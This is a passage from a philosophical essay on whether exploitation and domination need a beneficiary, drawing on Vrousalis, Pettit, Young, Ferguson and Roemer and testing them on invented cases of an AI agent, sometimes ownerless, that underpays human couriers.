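# Exploitation and Domination Without a Beneficiary: Structural Injustice and AI Agents That Serve No Human

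## Exploitation, domination and structural injustice: the terms and a test case

Exploitation and domination are two of the main wrongs that political philosophers identify in how people treat one another. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The usual example is an employer who grows rich on desperate workers. To dominate someone is to hold unchecked power over them, as a master does over a slave. Most theories of these wrongs start from the person who profits or commands.

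Sometimes no one fits the role of exploiter or dominator. Rents and wages can leave people badly off even when every landlord and employer keeps to the accepted rules. The political theorist Iris Marion Young called such cases structural injustice. AI agents raise the problem in another form. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by acting in the world, for instance by paying, hiring or contracting. It normally does this for a person or firm, but it could in principle keep running after its owner is gone, taking money from people and passing it to no one. An ownerless agent is one that no person directs and whose takings go to no person. If such an agent underpays the people it hires, does it exploit or dominate them? If it does neither, it is hard to say what their complaint is, even though they are still underpaid.

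### Exploitation

"Exploit" can be used without blame, as when a chess player exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Exploitation*, 2001). Vrousalis (2018) defines the blameworthy sense in *Exploitation*, with a definition he regards as a platitude. A exploits B when A benefits from a social relationship with B by taking advantage of B. In his standard example, A finds B in a pit and could easily get B out. A agrees to do so only if B pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract, and B signs the contract.

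The clause about benefit compares A's position with what it would have been if A and B had never dealt with each other. Vrousalis includes it to distinguish exploitation from a failed attempt at it. Suppose A offers to rescue a drowning child for a million dollars, then immediately withdraws the offer. Vrousalis holds that A has behaved exploitatively but may not have exploited anyone. Most philosophers, though not all, accept the benefit condition, which is the claim that A exploits B only if A gains from dealing with B.

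Vrousalis uses "social relationship" to mean that A and B must actually interact. Someone who picks up a lost banknote gains from a stranger's bad luck without exploiting the stranger, because the two do not interact.

The moral objection to exploitation is mostly an objection to "taking advantage". Vrousalis separates what an exploiter uses, such as a person's ability to work, from the circumstance that lets the exploiter use it, such as the person's poverty. He calls the circumstance an exploitation-enabler. Theorists disagree about what makes the use wrong. Some point to harm, others to disrespect or unfairness, and others to a loss of freedom, as when one person dominates another for profit.

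Vrousalis uses a simple example to show that harm is an unreliable test of exploitation. A and B live off common land and earn 5 units each. A then fences the land and hires B, who does all the work and ends up with 6 units while A ends up with 100. An equal division would have given them 53 each. B is better off than before, so on the usual definition A has not harmed B, but the contract still looks exploitative. The same is true for many people who take a bad job because the alternative is no job.

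### Domination

The Romans used the word *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. Pettit (2026) starts from this history in *Domination and Subordination*, as do the other philosophers who call themselves republicans. Their name refers to an old tradition in which being free means having no master, not to a political party. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes Pettit's 1997 definition and calls it seminal. The definition also has three clauses: one party has dominating power over another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

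For Pettit, interfering means removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as replacing it, and deception counts as misrepresenting it. A "capacity" to interfere need not be in use, although Gädeke notes that Pettit does require it to be more or less ready for use. For example, a villain whose gun is at home does not yet dominate anyone in the park.

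Pettit uses "arbitrary" as a description rather than a reproach, to mean roughly "unchecked". Arbitrary power is power that its holder can use at will, without any check by the people it affects. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but kindly refrains at election time, so the worker speaks only with the employer's permission.

Pettit thinks that dominating someone's choice amounts to dominating the person when the choice is one of the basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society. In a modern society these plausibly include moving house, obtaining material resources and entering contracts. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, follows the republican theorist Frank Lovett in setting out a further condition, dependency. The weaker party is dependent if leaving the relationship would be unreasonably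 burdensome, even if it is possible.

Pettit's definition of domination doesn't require anyone to gain. A master who loses money on his slaves still dominates them. The definition does require another agent, individual or collective, on whose will the weaker party depends. If nobody gains from a harm, a charge of exploitation is hard to sustain because exploitation requires a benefit, but a charge of domination is hard to sustain only if nobody holds that power either. Someone can also gain from a harm when no agent holds such power.

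### Structural injustice

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, defines structural injustices as harms that come to people through structural processes in which many people participate. Her notion of structure includes institutional rules, everyday routines and physical things, such as railway lines whose location a city chose in the past. Her example is a single mother who cannot find a home she can afford, although no one she deals with has broken a rule. Young's one-sentence definition does not mention anyone who gains or who directs the process, but it does not exclude such people either.

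The term "structural injustice" has become looser with use. In *What Is Structural Injustice?*, Browne and McKeown (2024) report "a great deal of confusion" about its meaning, and their contributors define it in different ways. McKeown's own chapter applies it to a range of injustices, from those that nobody intended, could have foreseen or can remedy to those that powerful agents maintain because they benefit from them.

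### Who acts, who directs, who gains, who suffers

In the simplest cases, the same person decides on the unfair treatment, carries it out and gains from it. For example, a landlord doubles the rent of a tenant who cannot move, delivers the letter and spends the money, and the tenant suffers. Now suppose the landlord moves abroad, tells a letting agency to charge whatever it can get, and signs the income over to a daughter. The landlord still directs, but the agency acts and the daughter gains. Even if she has never heard of the tenant, she is a beneficiary in the sense of someone who ends up better off because of an unfair arrangement, whether or not she caused it.

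A firm spreads the roles more widely. In a parcel company that pays its warehouse staff badly, a shift manager applies the wage, the board has approved it, shareholders draw dividends, and part of the saving may reach customers as lower prices. Pension funds probably hold some of the shares, and a warehouse worker may have savings in one of them, so the same person can lose by the arrangement and receive a small share of the proceeds. Many philosophers also count a well-organised firm as a group agent, a collective that forms and acts on aims of its own. In that case, the firm itself may be directing the arrangement, rather than any particular person in it.

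In a charity, the people who direct the work and the people who gain from it can be entirely different. Imagine a hospice whose unpaid trustees hold down the nurses' wages to admit more patients. The trustees gain nothing from this. The patients do, but they have no part in the decision, and most are too ill to know about it. Real cases can be similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is at least plausible that hospitals or patients gain when medical interns work long hours for low pay. If someone exploits the interns, it would be strange to say that the patients do.

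The gains from exploitation can also pass to people who did not extract them. Vrousalis observes that in ancient societies, slaveowners took what slaves produced, and priests, politicians and states then took a share. He calls this second group "parasites of the second order" because they lived off the exploiting class.

"Suffers" has to cover people who get an unfair share as well as people who end up worse off than before, or it would exclude B on the fenced land. Also, whoever takes advantage of a weakness need not have created it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this distinction for social systems, where laws and customs can leave a group easy to take advantage of without gaining anything themselves.

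People, or organisations made up of people, fill every role in all three examples, but software already fills some of these roles elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes warehouse and delivery workers whose supervisor is an algorithm that sets their workloads and can cut their hours or dismiss them, typically with no way for them to contest it. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, goes further and argues from Pettit's account that certain AI systems, some of them innocent-looking, dominate the citizens of digital societies. There is usually a company or a state behind such a system, and the cases where there is none are harder.

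### The couriers

The following example is invented but plausible. RentAHuman, a real online marketplace with more than 787,000 profiles, advertises that AI agents can hire people there for tasks in the physical world, such as collecting a package.

An AI agent runs a delivery service in a town where its couriers can find no other work. Each courier brings in 16 dollars an hour, of which the agent pays the courier 6 and keeps 10. The agent also assigns the shifts and can stop hiring any courier at any time. It did not cause the shortage of jobs. For simplicity, the agent has no other costs, and customers pay the ordinary price for a delivery, so they save nothing from the low wage.

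How unequal the split is depends on the lowest hourly wage a courier would accept. If that is 4 dollars, each hour of work creates 12 dollars of surplus, the value left over after paying that minimum, and the agent gets 10 of the 12. An even split would mean a wage of 10 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which an employer takes 7 dollars of an 8-dollar surplus, and expresses doubt that an unequal split can by itself explain every case of exploitation.

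The case has four variants:

- OWNED. The 10 dollars go to a human owner, who set the agent up to earn money and can change its instructions.
- OWNERLESS. The owner has died without heirs. The agent carries on, nobody instructs it, and it spends the 10 dollars on its own computing.
- MARKET. Many ownerless agents compete for delivery contracts and underbid one another. An hour of courier work is still worth 16 dollars to the buyers, but the price has fallen to about 6, so no agent could pay more and survive. The 10 dollars stay with the buyers as savings, and the buyers are AI agents too, with no people behind them.
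- WASTE. The owner has died, as in OWNERLESS, but the 10 dollars pile up in an account that nobody can open, the agent included.

OWNERLESS removes both the human who gained and the human who directed, but leaves open whether the agent now gains. Computing keeps the agent running, but a pump also needs electricity, and we do not usually think that a pump is better off for having it. The answer depends on whether the agent is a welfare subject, a being for whom things can go better or worse. (Somebody presumably profits from selling the agent its computing, a complication that needs separate treatment.) WASTE rules out a gain to the agent, because there the money does nothing for anyone or anything.

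In MARKET, unlike in the other three variants, the agent could not raise the wage and stay in business, and a courier who leaves one agent will find that the next also pays 6 dollars. The shortfall in the wage no longer comes from any single agent's decision. This brings the case close to the kind that Young had in mind, except that the many participants on the paying side are machines.

Very little differs for the couriers across the four variants. In each, they earn 6 dollars an hour for the same work, have no better option, and could not tell from their payslips which variant they were in. Philosophers who disagree about exploitation, domination and structural injustice also disagree about which differences between the variants matter. The test for each account below is what someone who holds it should conclude about OWNED, OWNERLESS, MARKET and WASTE.

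## Whether an exploiter has to gain

In WASTE the agent withholds the same 10 dollars an hour as in OWNED, but nobody can spend the money. Anyone who thinks the couriers are exploited in OWNED but not in WASTE is probably relying on the benefit condition. Philosophers often assume that an exploiter must gain. None of the sixteen definitions collected in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry denies that the exploiter gains, but most do not mention it.

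### Exploiting and trying to exploit

Vrousalis defends the condition by pointing to failed attempts. Spelled out, his argument runs:

1. People can try to exploit someone and fail.
2. So something must be true of successful exploitation that is not true of failed attempts.
3. The difference is that a successful exploiter gains, even if the gain is trivial or soon lost.
4. So nobody exploits anyone without gaining.

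Few people would dispute steps 1 and 2. For step 3, Vrousalis relies on the withdrawn offer to rescue a drowning child. The would-be rescuer gains nothing, but there is also no transaction, so the example doesn't show whether exploitation requires the gain or the transaction.

In the original pit case, A makes B sign a sweatshop contract in return for an easy rescue. In a variant from Ferguson's *Are we all exploiters?* (2020), A asks for a fair price instead. A still gains and B is just as desperate, but Ferguson finds it hard to see how this could be exploitation. So gaining from a desperate person is not enough for exploitation. In another variant, B signs the sweatshop contract and works for a year, but A's warehouse burns down before A has sold anything. A has gained nothing, although B has done the same work as in the original case, on the same terms and for the same reason.

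If step 3 is right, A only tried to exploit B, which is an odd way to describe a year in a sweatshop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a sweatshop owner drives his workers hard but the product unexpectedly has no market value. The encyclopedia leaves open whether he has exploited them.

*Exploitation* (Wood 1995) defines exploiting a person as making use of her or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. This definition does not mention gain, and it also distinguishes exploiting from trying to exploit. The sweatshop owner makes use of his workers for as long as they work, but the rescuer who takes back his demand never makes use of the child. Someone who adopts Wood's definition can therefore accept steps 1 and 2 and reject step 3.

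Another of Vrousalis's cases supports the condition better. Charlotte is in love with Werther, who is indifferent to her, and she gives away her livelihood in presents to him. He is flattered and accepts everything, without giving anything back or discouraging her. Vrousalis judges that Werther exploits Charlotte. But suppose Werther had left every parcel unopened on the doorstep. Charlotte would be just as poor, and perhaps he should have told her to stop, but it would be strange to say he exploited her. Still, gain may matter here only because Werther doesn't use Charlotte in any way other than enjoying her presents. The sweatshop owner sets the hours and gives the orders, so he uses his workers even if he never makes a sale.

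### Too much for A or too little for B

Many theorists think exploitation is wrong because it divides something unfairly. *Exploitation's grounding problem* (Ferguson 2024) describes and then criticises the standard account, on which A wrongs B by taking a greater share of the benefits of their interaction than he ought to. This account implies the benefit condition, since A can't take too large a share without getting a share.

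We rarely have to ask whether the objection is that the exploiter gets too much or that the exploited person gets too little, because it is usually the same money. The earlier Stanford entry describes a hardware store that raises the price of a snow shovel from 15 to 30 dollars after a blizzard. If 15 dollars is the fair price, the store's excess and the customer's loss are the same 15 dollars.

The two no longer coincide if the exploiter's share disappears. The first three rows below are from Vrousalis's example of the fenced common land. The last row is an added case in which everything A would have gained rots in the field.

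| | A gets | B gets | A's gain over the common land | B's shortfall from an equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common land | 5 | 5 | 0 | n/a |
| Enclosure, sweatshop contract | 100 | 6 | 95 | 47 |
| Enclosure, equal division | 53 | 53 | 48 | 0 |
| Enclosure, sweatshop contract, A's gain rots | 5 | 6 | 0 | 47 |

In the last row, A is no better off than on the common land and has one unit less than B, so an objection that A got too much no longer applies. An objection that B got too little is unaffected, because B is still 47 units short of an equal division.

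An example in the Stanford entry favours the first view. Two people could have 50 units each, but they irrationally destroy some and end up with 40 each. The entry describes this as odd but not unfair. However, both people in this example choose the waste and lose equally by it. In the crop case, B had no say in whether the crop rotted, and A had fixed B's pay at 6 units before anything rotted.

The benefit condition also makes exploitation depend on when A loses the crop, which seems irrelevant to B's complaint. Vrousalis counts even a short-lived gain, so A exploits B if the crop rots after a week in A's barn, but perhaps not if it rots in the field.

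### Cruelty, discrimination and vandalism

The benefit condition also seems to separate exploitation from other wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an employer who refuses to hire someone because of race. The employer wrongs the applicant but gains nothing, so it would be odd to call this exploitation. The term seems to fit better when someone gains. American women were once shut out of law and medicine, and many became schoolteachers. According to the encyclopedia, this discrimination may also have been exploitative to the extent that society benefited from a supply of highly qualified teachers, even if nobody intended that.

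On the same account, the unemployed may be oppressed, but they are not exploited unless we can specify how someone gains from their having no work. Marxists can point to such a gain, because competition from the unemployed lets employers pay less. But in that case, on this account, it is the employed who are exploited.

A vandal who smashes a stranger's window also normally gains nothing and exploits nobody. But Wood's definition also excludes both cases, because neither the vandal nor the racist employer makes use of the victim. These cases therefore don't show that an exploiter has to gain.

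Cruelty is a harder case for the benefit condition. The Stanford entry contrasts the underpaid medical interns with medical students whose superiors insult them, and says there is no reason to think that anyone gains "in any normal sense" from the insults. But a bully who enjoys humiliating students gets something he wants. If this counts as a gain, the benefit condition doesn't separate cruelty from exploitation. Otherwise, defenders of the condition need to explain which gains count.

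### Goals and real interests

Ehring (2025), in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*, distinguishes two kinds of benefit. A benefits subjectively from dealing with B if the dealing helps satisfy one of A's actual and current goals or desires, and objectively if it promotes one of A's real interests. Some philosophers restrict real interests to states of mind, such as pleasure, while others include things outside the mind, such as health.

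Older definitions of exploitation tend to blur this distinction. Joel Feinberg wrote that an exploiter makes "a profit or gain" by turning some characteristic of the other person to his own advantage, which could be either kind of benefit. Allen Buchanan wrote that exploiters use people for their own advantage "or for the sake of" their own ends. Those ends can include a cause that does the exploiter no good.

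Ehring argues that wrongful exploitation does not require an objective benefit to the exploiter. Suppose a rich man wants a stone wall on an island he will never visit. He hires people who can find no other work, pays them almost nothing, and never learns that they finished the wall. He gets the wall he wanted, but it brings him no pleasure, health or company. If exploitation requires an objective benefit, he may not have exploited the builders. Their complaint would then depend on what makes his life go well, which seems irrelevant.

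A defender of the objective requirement could reply that getting what you want is itself a real interest. The rich man would then benefit objectively, but so would anyone who reached a goal, and little of the disagreement would remain.

We could reject the objective requirement and still keep the benefit condition by requiring a subjective benefit. But that requirement may be too easy to meet, because on Ehring's definition advancing one goal is enough. The owner of the burnt warehouse wanted to make money and failed, but he also wanted shirts sewn, and the workers sewed them. If the smaller goal counts, almost everyone who succeeds in using another person benefits, and the benefit condition adds very little to Wood's definition. To make the condition more restrictive, we could count only the goal that the whole arrangement was meant to serve. The owner would then have gained nothing, since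 he ran the factory for profit, while the bully would still have gained, since the whole purpose was to humiliate students.

In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, Ferguson takes no position on whether benefits are subjective, objective or a mixture, and asks only that interests and benefits be defined consistently. For example, we can't count the rich man's wall as a benefit because he wanted it, and then ignore what the builders wanted when we work out what they got from the job.

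### Gains given away and schemes that backfire

Suppose a factory owner underpays her workers and gives all the profit to a malaria charity. If she receives the money first, she has gained in the ordinary way and then chosen how to spend it. If she instead arranges for the profit to go straight to the charity, it is harder to say what she gains.

Malmqvist and Szigeti's *Exploitation and Joint Action* (2019) discusses a similar example from Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book *Exploitation* is the basis for much of the later literature. A legal aid lawyer advises a client to reject a generous settlement because the lawyer wants to use the case to establish a new legal doctrine that would help a larger group. Malmqvist and Szigeti say that winning is the lawyer's aim, so achieving it could properly count as a benefit to her. By the same reasoning, the factory owner benefits when the charity gets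 the money.

This is a subjective benefit. If exploitation requires an objective benefit, the factory owner exploits her workers only if giving is good for her. Two owners could then run identical factories and support the same charity, and only the one whose life went better because of her giving would be an exploiter. The same problem arises for the trustees of the hospice that underpays its nurses.

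Schemes can also backfire. A moneylender might charge a desperate borrower 500 dollars in unfair interest and then have to pay a 2,000-dollar fine, which leaves him worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on exploitation treats an exchange like this as clearly exploitative, because an exploiter can derive an unfair benefit from the victim and still lose more through unforeseen costs. So the benefit condition must mean that the exploiter gets something from the victim at some point, even if he ends up worse off overall. The moneylender meets that condition because he collected the interest. The owner of the burnt warehouse meets it only if having the shirts sewn counts as a benefit.

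### When someone else gets the money

Malmqvist and Szigeti are mainly interested in cases where A exploits B and the gains go partly or wholly to a third party, C. They start from an elderly man who hires a migrant woman to do his housework. She has few other options, so he pays her very little, and he can dismiss her whenever he likes. They think there is a good case that he exploits her. They then add a son in three different ways:

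- The fortunate son no longer lives at home. His father gives him the money saved on the woman's wages, and he has no idea where it came from.
- The exacting son keeps asking for money and tells his father to cut his household costs. He knows where the money comes from when it arrives.
- The son at home suggests hiring the woman, interprets for his father and enjoys the meals she cooks.

Malmqvist and Szigeti regard the fortunate son as an innocent beneficiary. They blame the exacting son for knowingly contributing to the exploitation, but don't think he exploits the woman himself, since he doesn't set her wages or decide whether she keeps her job. The son at home differs from both because he cooperates with his father. They argue chiefly that some third parties act jointly with the exploiter and share responsibility for the exploitation. In their view, treating everyone who profits as an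 exploiter would obscure what is distinctively wrong with exploiting someone.

Their cases show that gaining from exploitation doesn't make someone an exploiter, but they may not show that someone can exploit without gaining. The exacting son's father passes on what he saves, so defenders of the benefit condition have to explain how he gains. They could say that he gained when he had the savings to give away, or that he gained by doing what his son wanted, as the lawyer gains by winning her test case. Malmqvist and Szigeti caution against taking the second explanation too far. A father who cares about his son will share some of the son's good fortune, but counting each benefit to the son as an equal benefit to the father would imply an unrealistically intimate relationship.

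A third option is to require only that someone gains. Judith Tormey wrote in 1974 that exploitation necessarily involves benefits or gains "of some kind to someone", and she did not say that the person who gains must be the exploiter. This condition covers the father and the charitable factory owner, but not cases where nobody gains, such as the burnt warehouse.

Wertheimer also discusses exploitation by proxy. If C authorises A to get something from B for C, A may be only the means by which C exploits B. Malmqvist and Szigeti accept that C is then the exploiter in the ordinary sense, even though C never deals with B directly.

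### Intention and awareness

An exploiter may gain without aiming to. Steiner (2017), in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, argues that exploitative acts need not be intentional, because exploitation is a form of injustice. This fits his earlier account, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which A exploits B when a prior injustice lets A gain more, and makes B gain less, than they otherwise would have. If B works for A at 2 dollars an hour because someone unjustly deprived B of other work, A exploits B, but the same wage is not exploitative if B simply lacks valuable skills. The account doesn't depend on A's intentions, but it does require A to gain, so anyone who accepts it is still committed to the benefit condition.

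Ferguson agrees that exploiters need not intend to exploit, but he thinks their state of mind matters in another way, because unfair transactions are everywhere. He pays 5 dollars for a return bus ticket, and the ride's value to him changes with the weather and whether he has a class to teach. The price stays the same, so on most days the gains are unfairly divided in one direction or the other. If every unfair transaction were exploitation, either he or the bus company would be exploiting the other on most mornings, and nobody could tell which one was the exploiter.

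He therefore looks for a second requirement, and rejects several candidates:

- He rejects intention because of a company that opens a shop in a region for strategic reasons and foresees that it can pay unfair wages there. Saving on wages isn't the aim, but the company is still to blame for underpaying.
- Knowledge fails because of a man who sells an apple for 151 dollars on a Tuesday. He believes that the sale is unfair, but only because he thinks that odd-numbered prices are unfair on Tuesdays. His belief is true but unjustified, so it isn't knowledge.
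- A belief that the transaction is unfair is also too much to ask. Someone might think that exploitation is about domination and has nothing to do with fairness, and go ahead anyway.

In Ferguson's final version, A exploits B if and only if A gains unfairly from B, and A either believes that these gains wrong B or is culpably unaware that they do. "Culpably unaware" means that A is to blame for not realising it. Ferguson calls the unfair gain the *actus reus* (wrongful act) and A's attitude or negligence the *mens rea* (guilty mind), terms borrowed from criminal law.

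The obvious objection is that, under Ferguson's definition, a slave owner who is blamelessly ignorant that slavery is wrong does not exploit his slaves. An owner might be blameless if he had doubts about slavery, studied the question, and found only propaganda that reassured him. Ferguson largely accepts this implication. He argues that such slave owners must have been extremely rare, that their unfair gain is still wrong, and that slavery involves other wrongs too. Many readers will still think that the slaves are exploited even if their owner's ignorance is blameless.

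Ferguson's first requirement is that exploiters actually gain, whether or not they aim to. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation*, a chapter for an Oxford collection on exploitation, attributes to Vrousalis the claim that every account must include "advantage-taking in order to obtain benefits". That phrase describes an aim, but Vrousalis's own clause requires only that A benefits. Ferguson's definition can count the company with the strategic shop as an exploiter, because it gains from low wages without aiming to, but not the owner of the burnt warehouse, who aims to gain and doesn't. A definition that required an aim instead could count the warehouse owner but not the company.

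### What people call exploitative

Philosophers usually test definitions like these against their own judgments. *What exploitation is* (Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public, which collected over 23,000 ratings.

The study's registration, *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (2022), sets out the design. The researchers wrote 31 short scenarios about making, buying and selling mugs. Each participant read ten, starting with the same two control scenarios, and the philosophers could choose to read ten more. After each scenario, they rated how exploitative it was, from 0 ("not at all exploitative") through 50 ("moderately") to 100 ("maximally"). The researchers recruited the philosophers mostly through philosophy blogs and direct emails. They recruited the public through an online survey platform,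 in one mainly British wave and one American wave.

The researchers varied three main features: whether one party exercised power, whether there was inequality, and whether the scenario was relational. They also varied luck, unmet basic needs, disrespect, and whether the power had an unjust source.

The vast majority of participants rated the scenario as not at all exploitative when both parties benefited equally and neither had special power. Ratings rose when one side gained more and when one side had monopoly power. Together the two features had a significantly larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, according to Ferguson's summary of the paper. Ratings rose further when the power had an unjust source, while disrespect and bad luck mattered much less. Philosophers and the public largely agreed, though philosophers gave slightly more weight to power and the public gave slightly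 more to unequal outcomes and disrespect.

This is good evidence that people care about both power and unequal gains, but weak evidence about the benefit condition, because the researchers didn't test cases in which the stronger party gained nothing. A monopolist who gains no more than the customer still gains something. Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026) describes the pattern as vindicating the view that exploitation is an unjust use of power "to gain at the expense of another", but the survey doesn't show what people would say if nobody gained.

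The wording of the question is also a problem, because participants rated how exploitative a *scenario* was, and Vrousalis thinks behaviour can be exploitative even if nobody is exploited, as with the withdrawn offer to the drowning child. A high rating for a scenario without any gain would therefore not refute him. A better test would be to show people the burnt warehouse case and ask whether the owner exploited the workers or only tried to.

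### OWNED, OWNERLESS and WASTE

The table applies the two readings of "benefit" to three of the courier cases. It omits MARKET, which involves the economy as a whole and is better discussed with exploitation by systems.

| | If meeting a goal is enough | If a real interest is needed |
|---|---|---|
| OWNED | The owner gains | The owner gains |
| OWNERLESS | The agent gains, if it has goals in the relevant sense | The agent gains only if it is a welfare subject |
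| WASTE | It depends on the agent's goal | Nobody gains |

Gaining is at most one of several requirements for exploitation, so a party marked "gains" in the table is not necessarily an exploiter. The other requirements are easy to meet in OWNED, where the owner set up the agent to make money and it does so by paying 6 dollars an hour to people who have no alternative. This fits Wertheimer's idea of a proxy, with the owner as the exploiter and the agent as the means. An owner who never checked the wages might claim ignorance, but on Ferguson's account that ignorance would normally be culpable.

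In OWNERLESS, whether the agent gains depends on what the computing does for it. If meeting a goal is enough, and the agent has goals in the relevant sense, then it gains, because the computing lets it keep pursuing them. No one would have to show that the agent can be better or worse off. Ehring's conclusion therefore matters more here than in ordinary cases, where exploiters usually get what they want and also benefit from it. If a real interest is needed and the agent has none, the benefit condition implies that the agent does not exploit the couriers, even though their wage is the same as in OWNED.

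WASTE rules out an objective gain, but a subjective one is harder to rule out. If the agent's goal is simply to increase the account's balance, it meets that goal with every delivery, even though nobody can open the account. If its goal is to pay for something, the money never gets there, and the agent is in the same position as the owner of the burnt warehouse. On Wood's definition, the account doesn't matter, only whether the agent makes use of the couriers by taking advantage of their lack of other work.

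## Exploitation by groups and economic systems

In MARKET no agent could pay the couriers more and stay in business, so it seems unfair to call any one agent the exploiter. But the couriers still get 6 dollars for an hour of work that is worth 16 to the buyers. Many theorists would say that the economy exploits them, or that one group within it does. Malmqvist and Szigeti describe a dispute among philosophers over whether exploitation lies in single transactions or in social structures. They expect both sides to accept that some exploitation has nothing to do with structures. Even in a perfectly equal society, people would sometimes be imprudent or distracted, and others could take advantage of that.

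A theory of exploitation by systems might not require an exploiter, a beneficiary, or either one. Most of the theories below do not require an individual exploiter, but few of them work if nobody benefits.

### Marx's surplus labour

Karl Marx measured exploitation as the ratio of surplus to necessary labour time, which he discusses in *Capital Volume One* under the heading "The Degree of Exploitation of Labour-Power". Necessary labour covers the worker's own upkeep, and surplus labour is anything beyond that. In his example, necessary labour takes 6 hours, so the ratio is 1/6 for a 7-hour day and 3/6 for a 9-hour day. For a 12-hour day it is 6/6, or 100 percent, and the employer in effect pays for only half the day.

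The same calculation works roughly for the couriers if we use the price of a delivery as a proxy for the value of the labour. In an 8-hour shift, a courier brings in 128 dollars and earns 48, which is what 3 hours of deliveries bring in. The other 5 hours are surplus, so the ratio of surplus to paid hours is 5/3, or about 167 percent. This ratio is the same in OWNED, OWNERLESS and WASTE because the calculation doesn't depend on where the money goes.

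But Marx saw the surplus as more than a loss to the worker. He described surplus-value as the self-expansion of capital, meaning that the money someone puts into production comes back as a larger sum. On this description, capital can grow without making any capitalist happy. OWNERLESS is close to a pure case of this, since the agent puts 10 of every 16 dollars back into its own operation. WASTE is different, because nobody can reinvest the money in the locked account.

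Modern Marxists usually restate the idea without Marx's theory of value. Vrousalis (2019), in *How exploiters dominate*, uses a definition called unequal exchange. It holds between A and B when A receives more labour, in the form of goods A consumes, than A gives, while B receives less than B gives. A and B can be individuals, groups or whole classes. Vrousalis gives the example of a master with two slaves, one who produces a surplus, which the master takes, and one who produces just enough to stay alive. Vrousalis finds it plausible that the master exploits only the first.

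Unequal exchange isn't enough for exploitation, since one group might freely give the other presents, but Vrousalis thinks it is necessary for economic exploitation. Oddly, this implies that a master who burns the surplus no longer exploits either slave, unless burning the surplus counts as consuming it. The productive slave works as hard as before, but nobody receives the extra labour. Replacing individuals with classes makes no difference, because a class must also receive the labour.

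### Roemer's withdrawal test

The economist John Roemer thinks exploitation depends on who owns what, rather than on how many hours of labour people exchange. Vrousalis reports one of his examples, in which a rich person hires a poor person as a servant for life. Because of their preferences about work and consumption, the servant's wages buy more labour than the servant gives. Labour therefore flows from rich to poor, but Roemer held at the time that the rich person was still the exploiter.

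Roemer (2020), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, restates his test for a society divided into two groups. One group exploits the other if:

1. the exploited group would be better off if it withdrew from the society with its per capita share of productive assets;
2. the exploiting group would be worse off if it withdrew with its own per capita share;
3. the exploiting group would be worse off if the exploited group withdrew with only what it owns now.

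Suppose ten workers run all the machines in a small economy and produce 100 units. The workers receive 6 units each, and two idle owners receive 20 each. Output is proportional to the number of machines in use, and one person can run at most a tenth of the total.

If the workers leave with their share, ten twelfths of the machines, they produce about 83.3 units, or 8.3 each, which is 2.3 more than before. The owners keep two twelfths and have to start working. They also end up with 8.3 each, a loss of 11.7. If the workers instead leave with only their labour, the two owners can run just a fifth of the machines and get 10 units each, half of what they had. All three conditions hold, so the owners exploit the workers.

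Because of the condition about leaving empty-handed, not everyone who is poor counts as exploited under the test. Imagine two more people who own nothing, have no jobs and receive nothing. If they were given a share of the machines, they would gain and everyone else would lose. But if they left with nothing, production would go on as before and no one else would be worse off, so by Roemer's test nobody exploits them. This fits the common view that the unemployed suffer some other wrong.

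The test depends on the owners having something to lose, not on what they do or intend. We can see how much this matters by changing what happens to their 40 units.

| | Each worker now | Each worker after a split | Others now | Others after a split | Exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two owners take 40 | 6 | 8.3 | 20 each | 8.3 each | Yes |
| Two owners, but the 40 units burn | 6 | 8.3 | 0 each | 8.3 each | No, the owners would gain |
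| No owners, and the 40 units burn | 6 | 10 | n/a | n/a | No, nobody would lose |
| No owners, and an AI agent takes 40 | 6 | 9.1 | 40 | 9.1 | Yes, if the agent counts as a member with an income |

When the units burn and there are no owners, the ten workers are the whole society. Their combined per capita share is all the machines, which would give them 10 units each. Each worker would therefore gain 4 units from a change in ownership, compared with 2.3 when there were owners. The arrangement is no longer exploitation, even though the workers lose more under it than before.

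Roemer could defend this result when the machines still have owners. If splitting the machines would benefit everyone, the arrangement is inefficient, and the owners have as much reason to end it as the workers do. This defence fails when the workers lose 40 units a round because a rule keeps the machines from them, and there are no owners who might agree to change the rule.

The last row depends on what counts as being worse off. Roemer measures it by income and leisure, and an AI agent that receives 40 units has an income in the bookkeeping sense. Read literally, the test could classify the agent as an exploiter even if nothing can be good or bad for it. But income presumably matters to Roemer because of what it does for people's lives. If so, such an agent cannot be made worse off by losing it.

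Vrousalis also reports that Roemer changed his mind about the third condition because of an example about Rich, who owns 3 units of capital, and Poor, who owns 1. Rich works all his own capital and wants to consume more. Poor only wants to get by and write poetry, so he hires Rich to work his unit and lives on what is left after paying him. On the original test, Rich exploits Poor, even though Poor employs him. Roemer came to think this was wrong, and replaced the condition with an explicit requirement that the exploiter gain by virtue of the other's labour.

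The sociologist Erik Olin Wright included a similar requirement in his definition. *Unfair advantage and exploitation* (2020) summarises his three features of exploitation: the welfare of some depends on the deprivation of others, some people have no control over productive resources, and the appropriation of the exploited people's labour links the two. When the 40 units burn and there are no owners, the workers still lack control of the machines, but nobody's welfare depends on their deprivation.

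### When a structure sets the terms

The philosopher Gabriel Wollner goes further than Roemer and allows that something other than a person or a class can be the exploiter. Wollner (2019), in *Anonymous exploitation*, distinguishes three forms:

- Non-individual exploitation involves group agents. A parcel company that underpays its staff is a simple example.
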